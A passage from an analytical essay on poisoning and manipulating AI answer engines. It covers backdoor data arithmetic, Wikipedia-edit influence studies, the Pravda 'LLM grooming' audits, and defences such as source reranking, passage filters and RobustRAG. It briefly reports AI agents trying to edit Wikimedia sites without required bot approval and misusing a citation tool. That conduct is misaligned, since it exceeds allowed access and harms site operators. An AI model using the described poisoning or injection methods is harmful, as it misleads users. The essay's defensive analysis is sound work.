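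The experiment didn't test whether 250 web pages could change a model's answers about a company or a politician, though the result is often taken to show that they could. Changing those answers is probably harder than planting a trigger, because a trigger phrase hardly ever appears in honest text, so almost nothing else in the training data teaches the model what should follow it. A claim about a well-known company has to compete with everything else people have written on the subject.

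A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose $k$ planted documents and $n$ honest ones cover the same point, and a model repeats each version in proportion to how often it saw it. The chance that it repeats the planted version is

$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

For a trigger, $n$ is zero, so the result is 1 however much unrelated text the developer adds. For a topic with 9,750 honest documents, 250 planted ones give a chance of 2.5%. If the developer collects ten times as much data and finds 97,500 honest documents, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Real models don't count documents this simply, and the failure with 100 documents shows that even an unopposed pattern needs some repetition. But a fixed number of planted documents is unlikely to keep having the same effect when honest text on the topic grows along with the dataset.

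Obscure subjects are closer to the backdoor case because $n$ is small. There might be only a handful of honest documents to counter a false claim about a little-known charity. Even then, a single Wikipedia edit puts the claim in one document rather than 250, unless other websites copy it.

A backdoor also works only when a user types the trigger, so it is a poor way to promote a product to the public. It may not survive further training either. When the researchers put a different backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then continued training on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

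### A test with real Wikipedia edits

An experiment published in 2026 came closer to testing ordinary advocacy. It used the 125 edits made by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that adds factual, sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as McDonald's and the African Development Bank. The experimenters wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's policy is, and 90 other questions about the same organisations and people. They used three methods to estimate whether the edits influenced small versions of Meta's Llama model.

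The first method compared how a passage and a question would each change the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the changes point in a similar direction, the passage may have helped the model learn to handle the question. The experimenters paired 36 of the edits with passages on other subjects from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the edits made up 68% of the five highest-scoring passages, compared with about 50% for the other questions.

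For the second method, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 118 edited passages and 118 unrelated ones, then estimated how removing each passage from the training data would change the model's predictions. They repeated this with the passages in five different orders. Every time, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group's edits. For the other questions, about half of them did.

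The third method trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the unrelated text. The table shows each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on unrelated text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The results don't support the experimenters' conclusion that the group's edits have already shaped how leading AI models discuss animal welfare. A model nearly always gets better at predicting text after training on it, so the third test mostly confirms that training works. In the first two tests, the passages about animal welfare would probably score highly whether or not the model had ever seen these edits on Wikipedia, because they resemble questions about animal welfare.

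The edits also made up half of the passages in the second test, a far larger share than they would in real training. Even if each edit had 1,000 tokens, all 125 together would be about 0.00005% of the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. The experimenters argue that two things would make up for most of this dilution: the extra weight given to Wikipedia in training and similar reports elsewhere on the web. But the extra weight raises the edits' share by a factor of perhaps five, which isn't nearly enough. And if news sites report the same facts, the model could learn them without the Wikipedia edit, so the edit would matter less.

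The experimenters acknowledge that they measured predictions rather than what a chatbot tells its users. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the articles from before the edits and one on the edited versions, and ask both the same questions. No one has done this at a realistic scale, so the effect of a few hundred Wikipedia edits on a large model is unknown.

### Wikipedia's protections and their failures

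Administrators can protect an article so that only established accounts can edit it. This would have stopped most of the partisan edits in British Columbia, which came from newcomers. Protection is less useful against a professional who keeps older accounts, and administrators usually protect a page only after someone notices trouble. Protecting every article in advance would shut out the new volunteers Wikipedia depends on.

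Sockpuppet investigations can expose a whole network at once. In the midterm case, administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts after finding that some of them shared devices and locations. Others had tried to restore the same text minutes or hours after Wikipedia blocked an earlier account. The investigations are public, and *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) recommends them to journalists as a source of leads. But an investigation depends on someone becoming suspicious, and it doesn't remove the text that the blocked accounts added.

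Wikipedia's software also blocks edits that add links to blacklisted websites. This works well against a single spam site, but a network like Pravda is harder to block because editors have to identify each new address, and DFRLab found links to 162 of them. A blacklist also can't stop someone from deleting a good source, as the sockpuppets did on AGRA's page.

The newest rules concern AI-written text. On 20 March 2026, volunteers on English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to create articles, after reports about AI text began to overwhelm them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The ban also covers rewriting. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists the exceptions as translation and basic copy-editing of an editor's own words. German Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban with the support of almost two thirds of voters,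 according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

These rules may reduce how much dubious text volunteers have to check, but editors can enforce them only if they recognise AI text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, an account of a training programme for new contributors, mentions clues such as bold type and bulleted lists in odd places, which a careful manipulator could easily remove. The rules also don't apply when people write the misleading text, as with the edits to AGRA's page, which predate ChatGPT.

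AI agents can break editing rules even when no one has planned a campaign. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit its sites without the disclosure and community approval it requires for bots. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the edits to Wikipedia pages were never published. In other edits, the agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from elsewhere. They seem to have been trying to reach other websites rather than to change Wikipedia's content.

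In the worst known failure, a contributor called Zhemao invented much of what Chinese Wikipedia said about medieval Russia. Over about ten years, she wrote more than 200 connected articles about wars, rulers and a silver mine that never existed. She did this without AI or a paying client. The articles were long and full of references, many to Russian works that few Chinese readers could check, and she used sockpuppets to support her own work. Other editors trusted her as an expert until a Chinese novelist researching the subject exposed the hoaxes in 2022. Editors then deleted them, but any dataset that already contained an older copy of Chinese Wikipedia would have kept them.

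## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

Most of the campaigns described so far used other people's websites, but the Pravda network, whose links turned up on Wikipedia, republishes pro-Kremlin material on its own sites. It publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone reads, so it is a good test of how much a campaign can achieve through volume alone. Two audits from 2025 seem to conflict. Chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of answers in one audit and in 5% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how the auditors worded their questions and scored the answers.

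### Millions of articles and few readers

VIGINUM (2024), a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first exposed the network. The agency identified its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Automated systems copy the network's material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels.

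The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, gives the fullest description of the Pravda network in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It counted 182 web addresses leading to 97 distinct sites. Most of the sites target a country, while others target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a leader such as Emmanuel Macron.

The project also produced the most quoted figure about the network, 3.6 million articles a year. It is an extrapolation from ten randomly chosen sites, which published 213.4 articles each, on average, in 48 hours. Multiplying this by 97 sites and 182.5 two-day periods gives

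$$213.4 \times 97 \times 182.5 \approx 3.8 \text{ million},$$

slightly more than the project reported. One site, in Serbian, supplied 52% of the articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million. On the other hand, the site aimed at the United States wasn't in the sample and published more in 48 hours than all ten put together. The network clearly publishes millions of articles, but nobody should treat 3.6 million as a count.

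Few people see the Pravda network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

### The grooming hypothesis

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended readers were probably machines, citing as evidence that the sites are hard for people to use. They have no search function, the scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text. VIGINUM had also found that the operators optimised the sites for search engines. The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb it and repeat its worldview.

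This evidence is suggestive, but it also fits a cheap operation whose managers don't care whether anyone reads the sites. The project itself offered two other possible motives, which could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to fill the web with the material so that people and other publishers come across it, or to make a story more believable by repeating it in many places.

The project's argument from timing is weaker. The project dates the network to February 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, but VIGINUM found technical links between the network and an older group of sites named after Ukrainian cities. The first of those sites went up in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT was released.

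NewsGuard cites a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda for Russia. He told officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So at least one propagandist had the idea, but Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, and his remark doesn't show what the people running the Pravda network intended.

### Two audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each story in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the story is true, and as a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

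The second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a Harvard journal. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

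| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The audits differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network than on how often they repeated false claims. In the second audit, none of the 96 answers to the three broad questions linked to the network, and excluding them raises the rate of links to 10.6%. Excluding the two chatbots that never cite sources raises NewsGuard's rate to 15.6%. The chatbots in both audits evidently found Pravda pages fairly often when asked about the network's more obscure stories.

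### How the same chatbots could produce both results

One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president never banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots explained why he had. A "why" question presupposes that the story is true, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer correctly. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no. None of the 32 answers they received linked to a Pravda site.

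NewsGuard used its three kinds of prompt equally, so its overall rate is the average of the rates for neutral, leading and malign prompts:

$$r = \frac{r_N + r_L + r_M}{3}.$$

Suppose a chatbot repeats false stories in response to 5% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malign ones. NewsGuard's method would give an overall rate of 33%, while an audit with only neutral prompts would give 5%. These rates are invented, and NewsGuard's report doesn't give the real ones. Without them, we can't work out from its 33% how often someone who asks an honest question would get a false story.

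The auditors also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. In 20 of the answers they did not count, the chatbot linked to a Pravda site and described the claim as unverified or the subject of conflicting reports. If NewsGuard's analysts had marked all 20 as misinformation, the rate would have risen from 5.0% to 9.9%. Scoring therefore explains some of the gap, but probably less than the wording does.

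The timing may also have contributed. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, more than six weeks after NewsGuard had published corrections of several of the same stories, so a chatbot that searched the web could have found those corrections.

Neither overall rate applies to chatbots in general. In the second audit, Copilot linked to the network in 27% of its answers and Grok in 6%, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. On three questions, Copilot linked to it all eight times it was asked. Repeating a question therefore added little information, so the 416 answers are closer to 52 independent observations, one for each combination of chatbot and question.

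A false answer also isn't proof that the network caused it. In the second audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and none of those 14 linked to a Pravda site. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots repeated a false claim in 151 answers, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network. Those links led to 92 different articles. NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million articles are "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes far beyond what these links show.

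### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the links result from data voids. If grooming had worked, they say, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow claims that reliable media hadn't covered. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using some designed to get around safety filters.

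McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report, accepts that data voids matter but says propagandists exploit them on purpose. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media invented and reported killed in Ukraine. Reliable news sites had no reason to write about a man who didn't exist, so several chatbots repeated the story.

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect a network exploiting voids to concentrate on obscure topics. I don't find this convincing, because a network that copies everything will fill many voids without looking for them. The two explanations are compatible, since the network can supply a false page that then gets retrieved because of the void. A void isn't sufficient,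 however, since ChatGPT and Gemini received the same questions as Copilot and never cited the network.

Sadeghi also reports that when NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sources. She takes this as evidence that blocking the sites won't solve the problem. The result also weakens the case that the network itself was important, because the chatbots could get the same stories without it.

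Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, says that three independent investigations made the finding credible. All three documented the network, but only NewsGuard's tested chatbots. NewsGuard, her former employer, and Alethea, her current one, have both had a commercial interest in the subject, since NewsGuard sells AI companies data for filtering out false claims and Alethea sells disinformation detection.

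### The network in training data

The grooming hypothesis was originally mostly about training data. These audits can't test that well because the chatbots could search the web, so a link to a Pravda site is evidence of live retrieval.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, but it could matter on subjects that few other pages cover.

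DFRLab tested whether a large Llama model from Meta had memorised such material by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model therefore won't necessarily learn a text just because it is in the archive.

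DFRLab couldn't run this test on Pravda articles because most of them are newer than the model's training data. It predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, but developers can prevent this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits have mostly looked at Russian propaganda in general. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

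The highest rates come from questions that researchers chose because reliable coverage was missing. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Data voids remain a problem even for more capable models, though the tests give little indication of how often ordinary users ask such questions.

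The largest audit covered Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These rates include answers that cited such a source to refute it.

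Latvian had the lowest rate, although small languages are commonly assumed to be more vulnerable. In tests Sadeghi describes, chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda sites in languages such as Finnish and Gaelic, where reliable pages are scarcer. Latvian media presumably covered their own election thoroughly, which suggests that the amount of good coverage of a topic matters more than the size of the language. The rates also didn't rise before the election, though they might have if a campaign had been flooding the web to influence it. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

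### Links from trusted websites

The network may have more influence through other people's websites than through its own. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside websites that linked to the network's articles in the year to July 2025 (*Link by link*, 2025). Its analysts examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English.

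On 81% of these pages, the writers treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin but not the influence operation, and only 3% explained what the network was. On the rest, the link appeared somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section. More than three quarters of the pages were on commentary sites, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also treated the articles as legitimate. The 81% covers only pages that linked to the network. Editors who recognised it would often have avoided linking to it, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five editors would be fooled.

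Such links could affect AI answers through search rankings. Google's ranking takes links into account, so a link from a respected newspaper might raise a Pravda article in the results. ISD warns that even a link in a critical article can have this effect, but it didn't measure whether the linked articles rose in the rankings or appeared in more AI answers.

The other way is for a trusted site to repeat the claim itself. An engine could then cite the trusted site, and the user would never see the name Pravda. Audits that count links to the network would miss this, so the low rates they report may understate its influence.

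The volume of articles on the network's own sites seems to give it breadth but not authority. With millions of articles, it is likely to have a page on almost any obscure pro-Kremlin claim, but it had no visible success on the broad questions in the second audit, where it competed with better sources. This fits the live tests by Liu and colleagues, in which volume was a poor substitute for a popular platform. The network's own sites are also easier for an engine to block than Reddit, because excluding Reddit would remove honest posts too.

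Nobody has yet separated the effect of links from the effect of volume. Researchers could compare Pravda articles that make similar claims, some with links from trusted sites and some without, and check which ones the engines retrieve.

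## Defences inside the answer engine

Besides blocking whole sites, such as those of the Pravda network, an answer engine can use other defences, which researchers have tested at every stage from the choice of sites to the finished answer. Filters that need little computing power mostly miss planted recommendations. Methods that limit any one page's influence on the answer do better, but they suit questions with a single correct answer, and a request for a good restaurant has many.

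### Leaving out user-generated content

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where ordinary users can publish. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM, one of their three deep-research agents, on all 176 questions with and without a blocklist of eight such domains.

| Average per report | All sources | User-generated sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
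| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Another language model scored the reports for breadth, novelty, relevance and depth. Blocking lowered the quality score by only 0.04 points, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score reflects missing information. They think it mostly measures how well the model writes, and a model can write a tidy report on brunch in Detroit without a single diner's account. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, which is plausible but goes further than these scores support. A better test would check whether the advice works, for example whether someone who follows the report can cancel their Comcast service.

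Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so an engine that did might lose less. But a fixed blocklist misses other sites where anyone can publish, and hacked ordinary sites. It wouldn't have stopped Germain's hot-dog article, which was on his own website.

After the glue episode, Google limited user-generated content only in answers that could mislead. Restaurant answers can still include diners' tips, but the engine has to identify risky questions first. For example, a question about sleeping better looks harmless but could easily lead to a supplement recommendation.

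### Ranking sites by authority

An engine can also keep forum posts but rank them below more reliable sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a very simple version, which multiplies a page's similarity to the query by a number for the reliability of its source:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{reliability}.$$

Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, while a government page has 0.6 and 0.9. When the two scores are multiplied, the government page ranks higher, with 0.54 against 0.45. But if no official page covers the subject, the forum post still comes first, so this method does little for data voids.

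The reliability numbers have to come from somewhere. At the Korean search company Naver, Lee, Back and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Authority*, had a model that reads both text and images score websites from 0 to 100. It saw a page's title, text and address along with a screenshot, because promotional sites often copy the language of trustworthy ones but give themselves away through their layout and advertisements. The researchers used the scores to train a smaller model that names authoritative sites for a query. A page $d$ from one of the $N$ named sites then gets a bonus on top of its ordinary relevance score:

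$$S_{\text{final}}(d) = S_{\text{rel}}(d) + \lambda \cdot \frac{N - \text{rank}(d) + 1}{N}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.6. With ten named sites, the first gets a bonus of 0.6 and the last 0.06.

In a blind comparison on 500 queries, human raters gave the new results 3.41 out of 5 for relevance and authority, up from 3.06. In a live test on Naver's search engine, clicks rose by 21% to 23%. This is unusually good evidence that authority scoring can work in a real product. But clicks don't measure accuracy, and neither test included anyone trying to fool the system.

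An attacker could imitate a trusted site. Mochizuki and Noguchi point to the Russian "Doppelganger" operation, which created more than 700 fake news sites, many of which copied the designs of real newspapers. They argue that an answer engine has to evaluate the publisher as well as the page.

A more basic problem for user-generated content is that Naver's system scores whole sites, so an honest Reddit post and a planted one either both get the same bonus or both get none. *AuthorityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the authority of 10,000 domains, has a similar limitation. It uses Google's old link-based PageRank scores as the correct answers, so a popular forum can have high authority even if strangers write everything on it.

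Scoring individual accounts would be more precise. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) allows a "source" to be anything from one social media account to an entire site. But most accounts have posted too little for anyone to estimate their reliability. An account with a long record isn't necessarily safe either, since the provider that Liu and colleagues paid $14 used accounts with earlier posts about other businesses.

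### Screening each passage

After an engine retrieves pages, a second model can check each passage for signs of manipulation. In the Cornell tests, checking only user-generated pages would add between 1.4 and 5.3 model calls per question, an increase of 7% to 11%. Checking every page would add 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many planted texts this defence would catch. They considered training a small classifier that needs little computation instead, but nobody has a suitable collection of planted and honest posts to train it on. The classifier would also tend to discard honest posts that recommend a brand.

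Perplexity filters need less computation and discard passages that a model predicts unusually poorly. They work well against some older attacks, which added strings of odd words to a document so that a search system would retrieve it. One such filter caught 94.2% of the documents from an older attack but only 8.7% of those from another, according to *SilentRetrieval* (2026).

Planted recommendations contain no such strings. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 real extracts from user-generated pages with 300 of similar length that contained planted text. The planted extracts were slightly less surprising on all three measures, probably because a language model wrote the additions and people wrote the rest. On the best measure, the planted extract was more fluent in 67.5% of random pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A normal filter would therefore tend to discard honest posts before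 planted ones.

Reversing the filter to discard the most fluent text wouldn't help much. Honest posts vary more in fluency than planted ones do, so many of the most fluent posts are honest. If the fluency scores of both groups roughly follow normal curves, a filter that discarded 5% of honest extracts would discard only about 3% of planted ones.

Other filters look for groups of similar passages. *TrustRAG* (2025) clusters passages by their embeddings, since several texts written to plant the same claim tend to be close together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) does something similar, then removes passages that conflict with the rest. These filters might have caught the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought, if the provider had reused the same text. A single planted passage is harder to catch, as in the Cornell attack, which altered one page. *TrustRAG* acknowledges that such a passage is mixed in with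 the clean ones. The filter may also throw out honest passages that land in the same cluster.

TrustRAG also compares the remaining passages with what the model already knows. This should help with false claims about subjects the model knows, such as Bitcoin, but it can't distinguish a new restaurant from an invented one.

Changing how the engine searches can work better than filtering the results. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a search that matched both words and meaning blocked every attack designed to fool only meaning-based search. When attacks were designed to fool both, 20% to 44% succeeded. The best detector scored 0.632 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. However, all these attacks depend on getting a new document into the results, whereas a comment in a popular thread appears there whenever the thread does.

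### Answering from each passage separately

The defences described so far try to keep planted text away from the model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead assumed that some would get through and limited the harm it could do. Their method, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question separately from each passage, so one bad passage can spoil only one of the answers.

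Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps only the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without access to the passages. A planted name that appears in only one answer out of ten is dropped, however often the passage behind that answer repeats it.

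With Xiang and colleagues' defence, attacks succeeded in at most 15% of cases when one passage in ten was bad, compared with 37% to 100% without it. The researchers could also prove that some answers were safe. On multiple-choice questions, one of their models was certain to answer 71% correctly whatever an attacker wrote in a single passage. On questions with short written answers, the guarantee covered between 26% and 38%. It fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

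RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. It also lost detail in longer answers, such as biographies, because a list of common keywords is a poor basis for writing them. One model's quality score for biographies fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a successor by some of the same researchers, avoids much of this loss. It also gets a separate answer from each page, then uses a small model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the full text of those pages to the main model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

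The table shows the percentage of questions about recent events that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from ten pages, one of which contained instructions hidden by the attacker. Tests with planted false facts showed a similar pattern.

| Method | No attack | Attack on the first page | Attack on the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

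ReliabilityRAG is nearly as accurate as an undefended system when nobody is attacking. With another model, it raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, a delay most users would accept.

Part of the defence's success seems to come from its preference for highly ranked pages. Shen and colleagues made its contradiction checks worthless by reversing each result with a probability of one half. When the attack was on the tenth page, Mistral-7B still answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 60% with working checks and 12% without the defence. Most of the improvement in that case therefore didn't depend on finding contradictions. When the attack was on the first page, the model scored 55% with the worthless checks, 68% with working checks and 49% without the defence.

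Trusting highly ranked pages makes sense if an attacker has to push a new page up the rankings, as Shen and colleagues assume, but less sense if the attacker can comment on a page that already ranks highly. In a version of the defence for 50 pages, the attacked page got past the defence on 61.4% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked last.

Recommendations are a deeper problem for the contradiction check because planted ones seldom contradict anything. Shen and colleagues argue that the check can find the attack, since an attacker who wants a product in the answer has to disagree with the honest pages. But if the check treats praise for different restaurants as a contradiction, it will also discard some honest pages whose writers prefer different restaurants, and if it doesn't, the planted restaurant will get through.

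One of their own tests shows how this could happen. They planted answers of the form "A or B", where A was correct and B was false, because the check rarely considers "A or B" to contradict "A". The bad page got past the check more often, on 72.4% of questions when it ranked first. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A. That is reassuring for questions with one right answer, but a seller would still benefit from an answer that lists both.

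### When one forum has most of the votes

Voting also assumes that bad passages are a minority, which may be false if many passages come from one site. Suppose an engine retrieves ten passages, gets an answer from each and takes the majority. If four passages are bad and the six honest ones all support the right answer, the right answer wins six to four. But if six of the ten come from the same forum, a campaign that has planted text in all six wins six to four, even though every other site is honest. Planting text on six unrelated sites would take six separate efforts, but a few accounts might reach six threads on one forum.

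The obvious remedy is to limit the number of votes per site. If site $d$ supplies $n_d$ passages and the cap is $c$, the total number of votes is

$$V = \sum_d \min(n_d, c).$$

A campaign wins if the sites it controls have more than $V/2$ votes. In the example, the other four passages come from four different sites.

| Cap per site | Forum's votes | Other sites' votes | Result if the campaign controls the forum |
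|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Planted answer wins |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Honest answer wins |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Honest answer wins |

The same cap does harm when the forum has the best evidence. For example, six owners on a specialist forum might each trace an unusual fault in an old car to the same part, while four general websites repeat outdated advice. The owners would win by six votes to four without a cap, but lose by four to two with a cap of two. The vote counts are the same as in the manipulated case, so a rule based only on vote counts can't protect users in that case without misleading them in this one.

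A cap also doesn't stop a campaign that uses several sites. The $14 service put posts on five platforms. If an engine retrieved one post from each, along with pages from four honest sites, the planted answer would win by five votes to four even if each site were limited to one vote. The Pravda network has 97 sites, and each would get its own vote.

An engine should therefore count independent sources instead of domains. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a workable test, which is to group pages by where their evidence originally came from. Two articles based on the same press release count as one source, and so do a report and its paraphrase. Articles by two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses count as two, even if they cover the same event.

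This test would count the Pravda network's many copies of a Telegram post as one source. In the car example, it would count six owners who had each repaired their own car as six separate sources. It is much weaker against astroturfing, because fake customers pose as people with separate first-hand experience.

### What several posts from one site are worth

Most groups of posts are neither completely independent nor exact copies. Forum members read one another's posts and may share the same mistaken belief, but each can still add something. If $k$ reports are equally reliable and their errors follow normal curves with correlation $\rho$ between any two, together they are worth

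$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports, as Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, explain. Six posts are worth six if their errors are unrelated, 2.4 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they are copies.

As a rough guide, the six car owners would outweigh four independent websites only if the correlation between the owners' errors were below 0.1. But websites that repeat outdated advice have often copied it from one another. If the correlation between the websites' errors were 0.5, the four sites would be worth only 1.6 independent reports, and the six owners would outweigh them even if the owners' errors had a correlation of 0.3. A cap per domain discounts the forum but treats four copied articles as independent.

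Shao and colleagues tested whether telling a model to count each source once improves its judgement. They wrote puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact, with three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models its value, so every puzzle had an exact correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3.00 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1.00 at 1.

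The instruction hurt strong models when reports from the same source were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly in all 744 of these puzzles. Their estimates were nearly exact without the instruction but typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did worse with the instruction when reports were independent and better when they were copies.

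These models were given the correlation between reports, which a real engine doesn't have. The correlation can also change when a manipulator arrives. If a forum's members had always written independently, an engine relying on past data would give too much weight to six posts from a new campaign. A strict cap is safer for supplements, where a planted answer could injure someone, than for car repairs, where losing the owners' advice may be the greater risk.

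### Training models to resist repetition

A developer can train the model not to be swayed by repeated claims, rather than removing them. Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition can outweigh a model's preference for reliable sources, tried this with Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of the model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting descriptions. When one description appeared twice, the copy learned to give the same answer that the original gave when each appeared once.

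The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D(T_U, S_U) + 0.8\, D(T_U, S_R),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. $T_U$ is the original model's answer without repetition, and $S_U$ and $S_R$ are the copy's answers without and with it. The first term keeps the copy close to the original, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government claim competed with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 percentage points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing claim came from social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The preference for the government grew from 3.4 points to 9.1, so the method can strengthen a model's original preference as well as preserve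 it. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, which suggests the model learned something general about repetition.

The repeated descriptions were exact copies in tables, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their test. On the web, people express the same claim in different words, and deleting everything similar would remove real agreement between independent sources. Training might handle this better, but the researchers haven't tested it on paraphrased posts or on a larger model. Training also doesn't protect against a single planted comment, because there is no repetition to ignore.

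### Checking the finished answer

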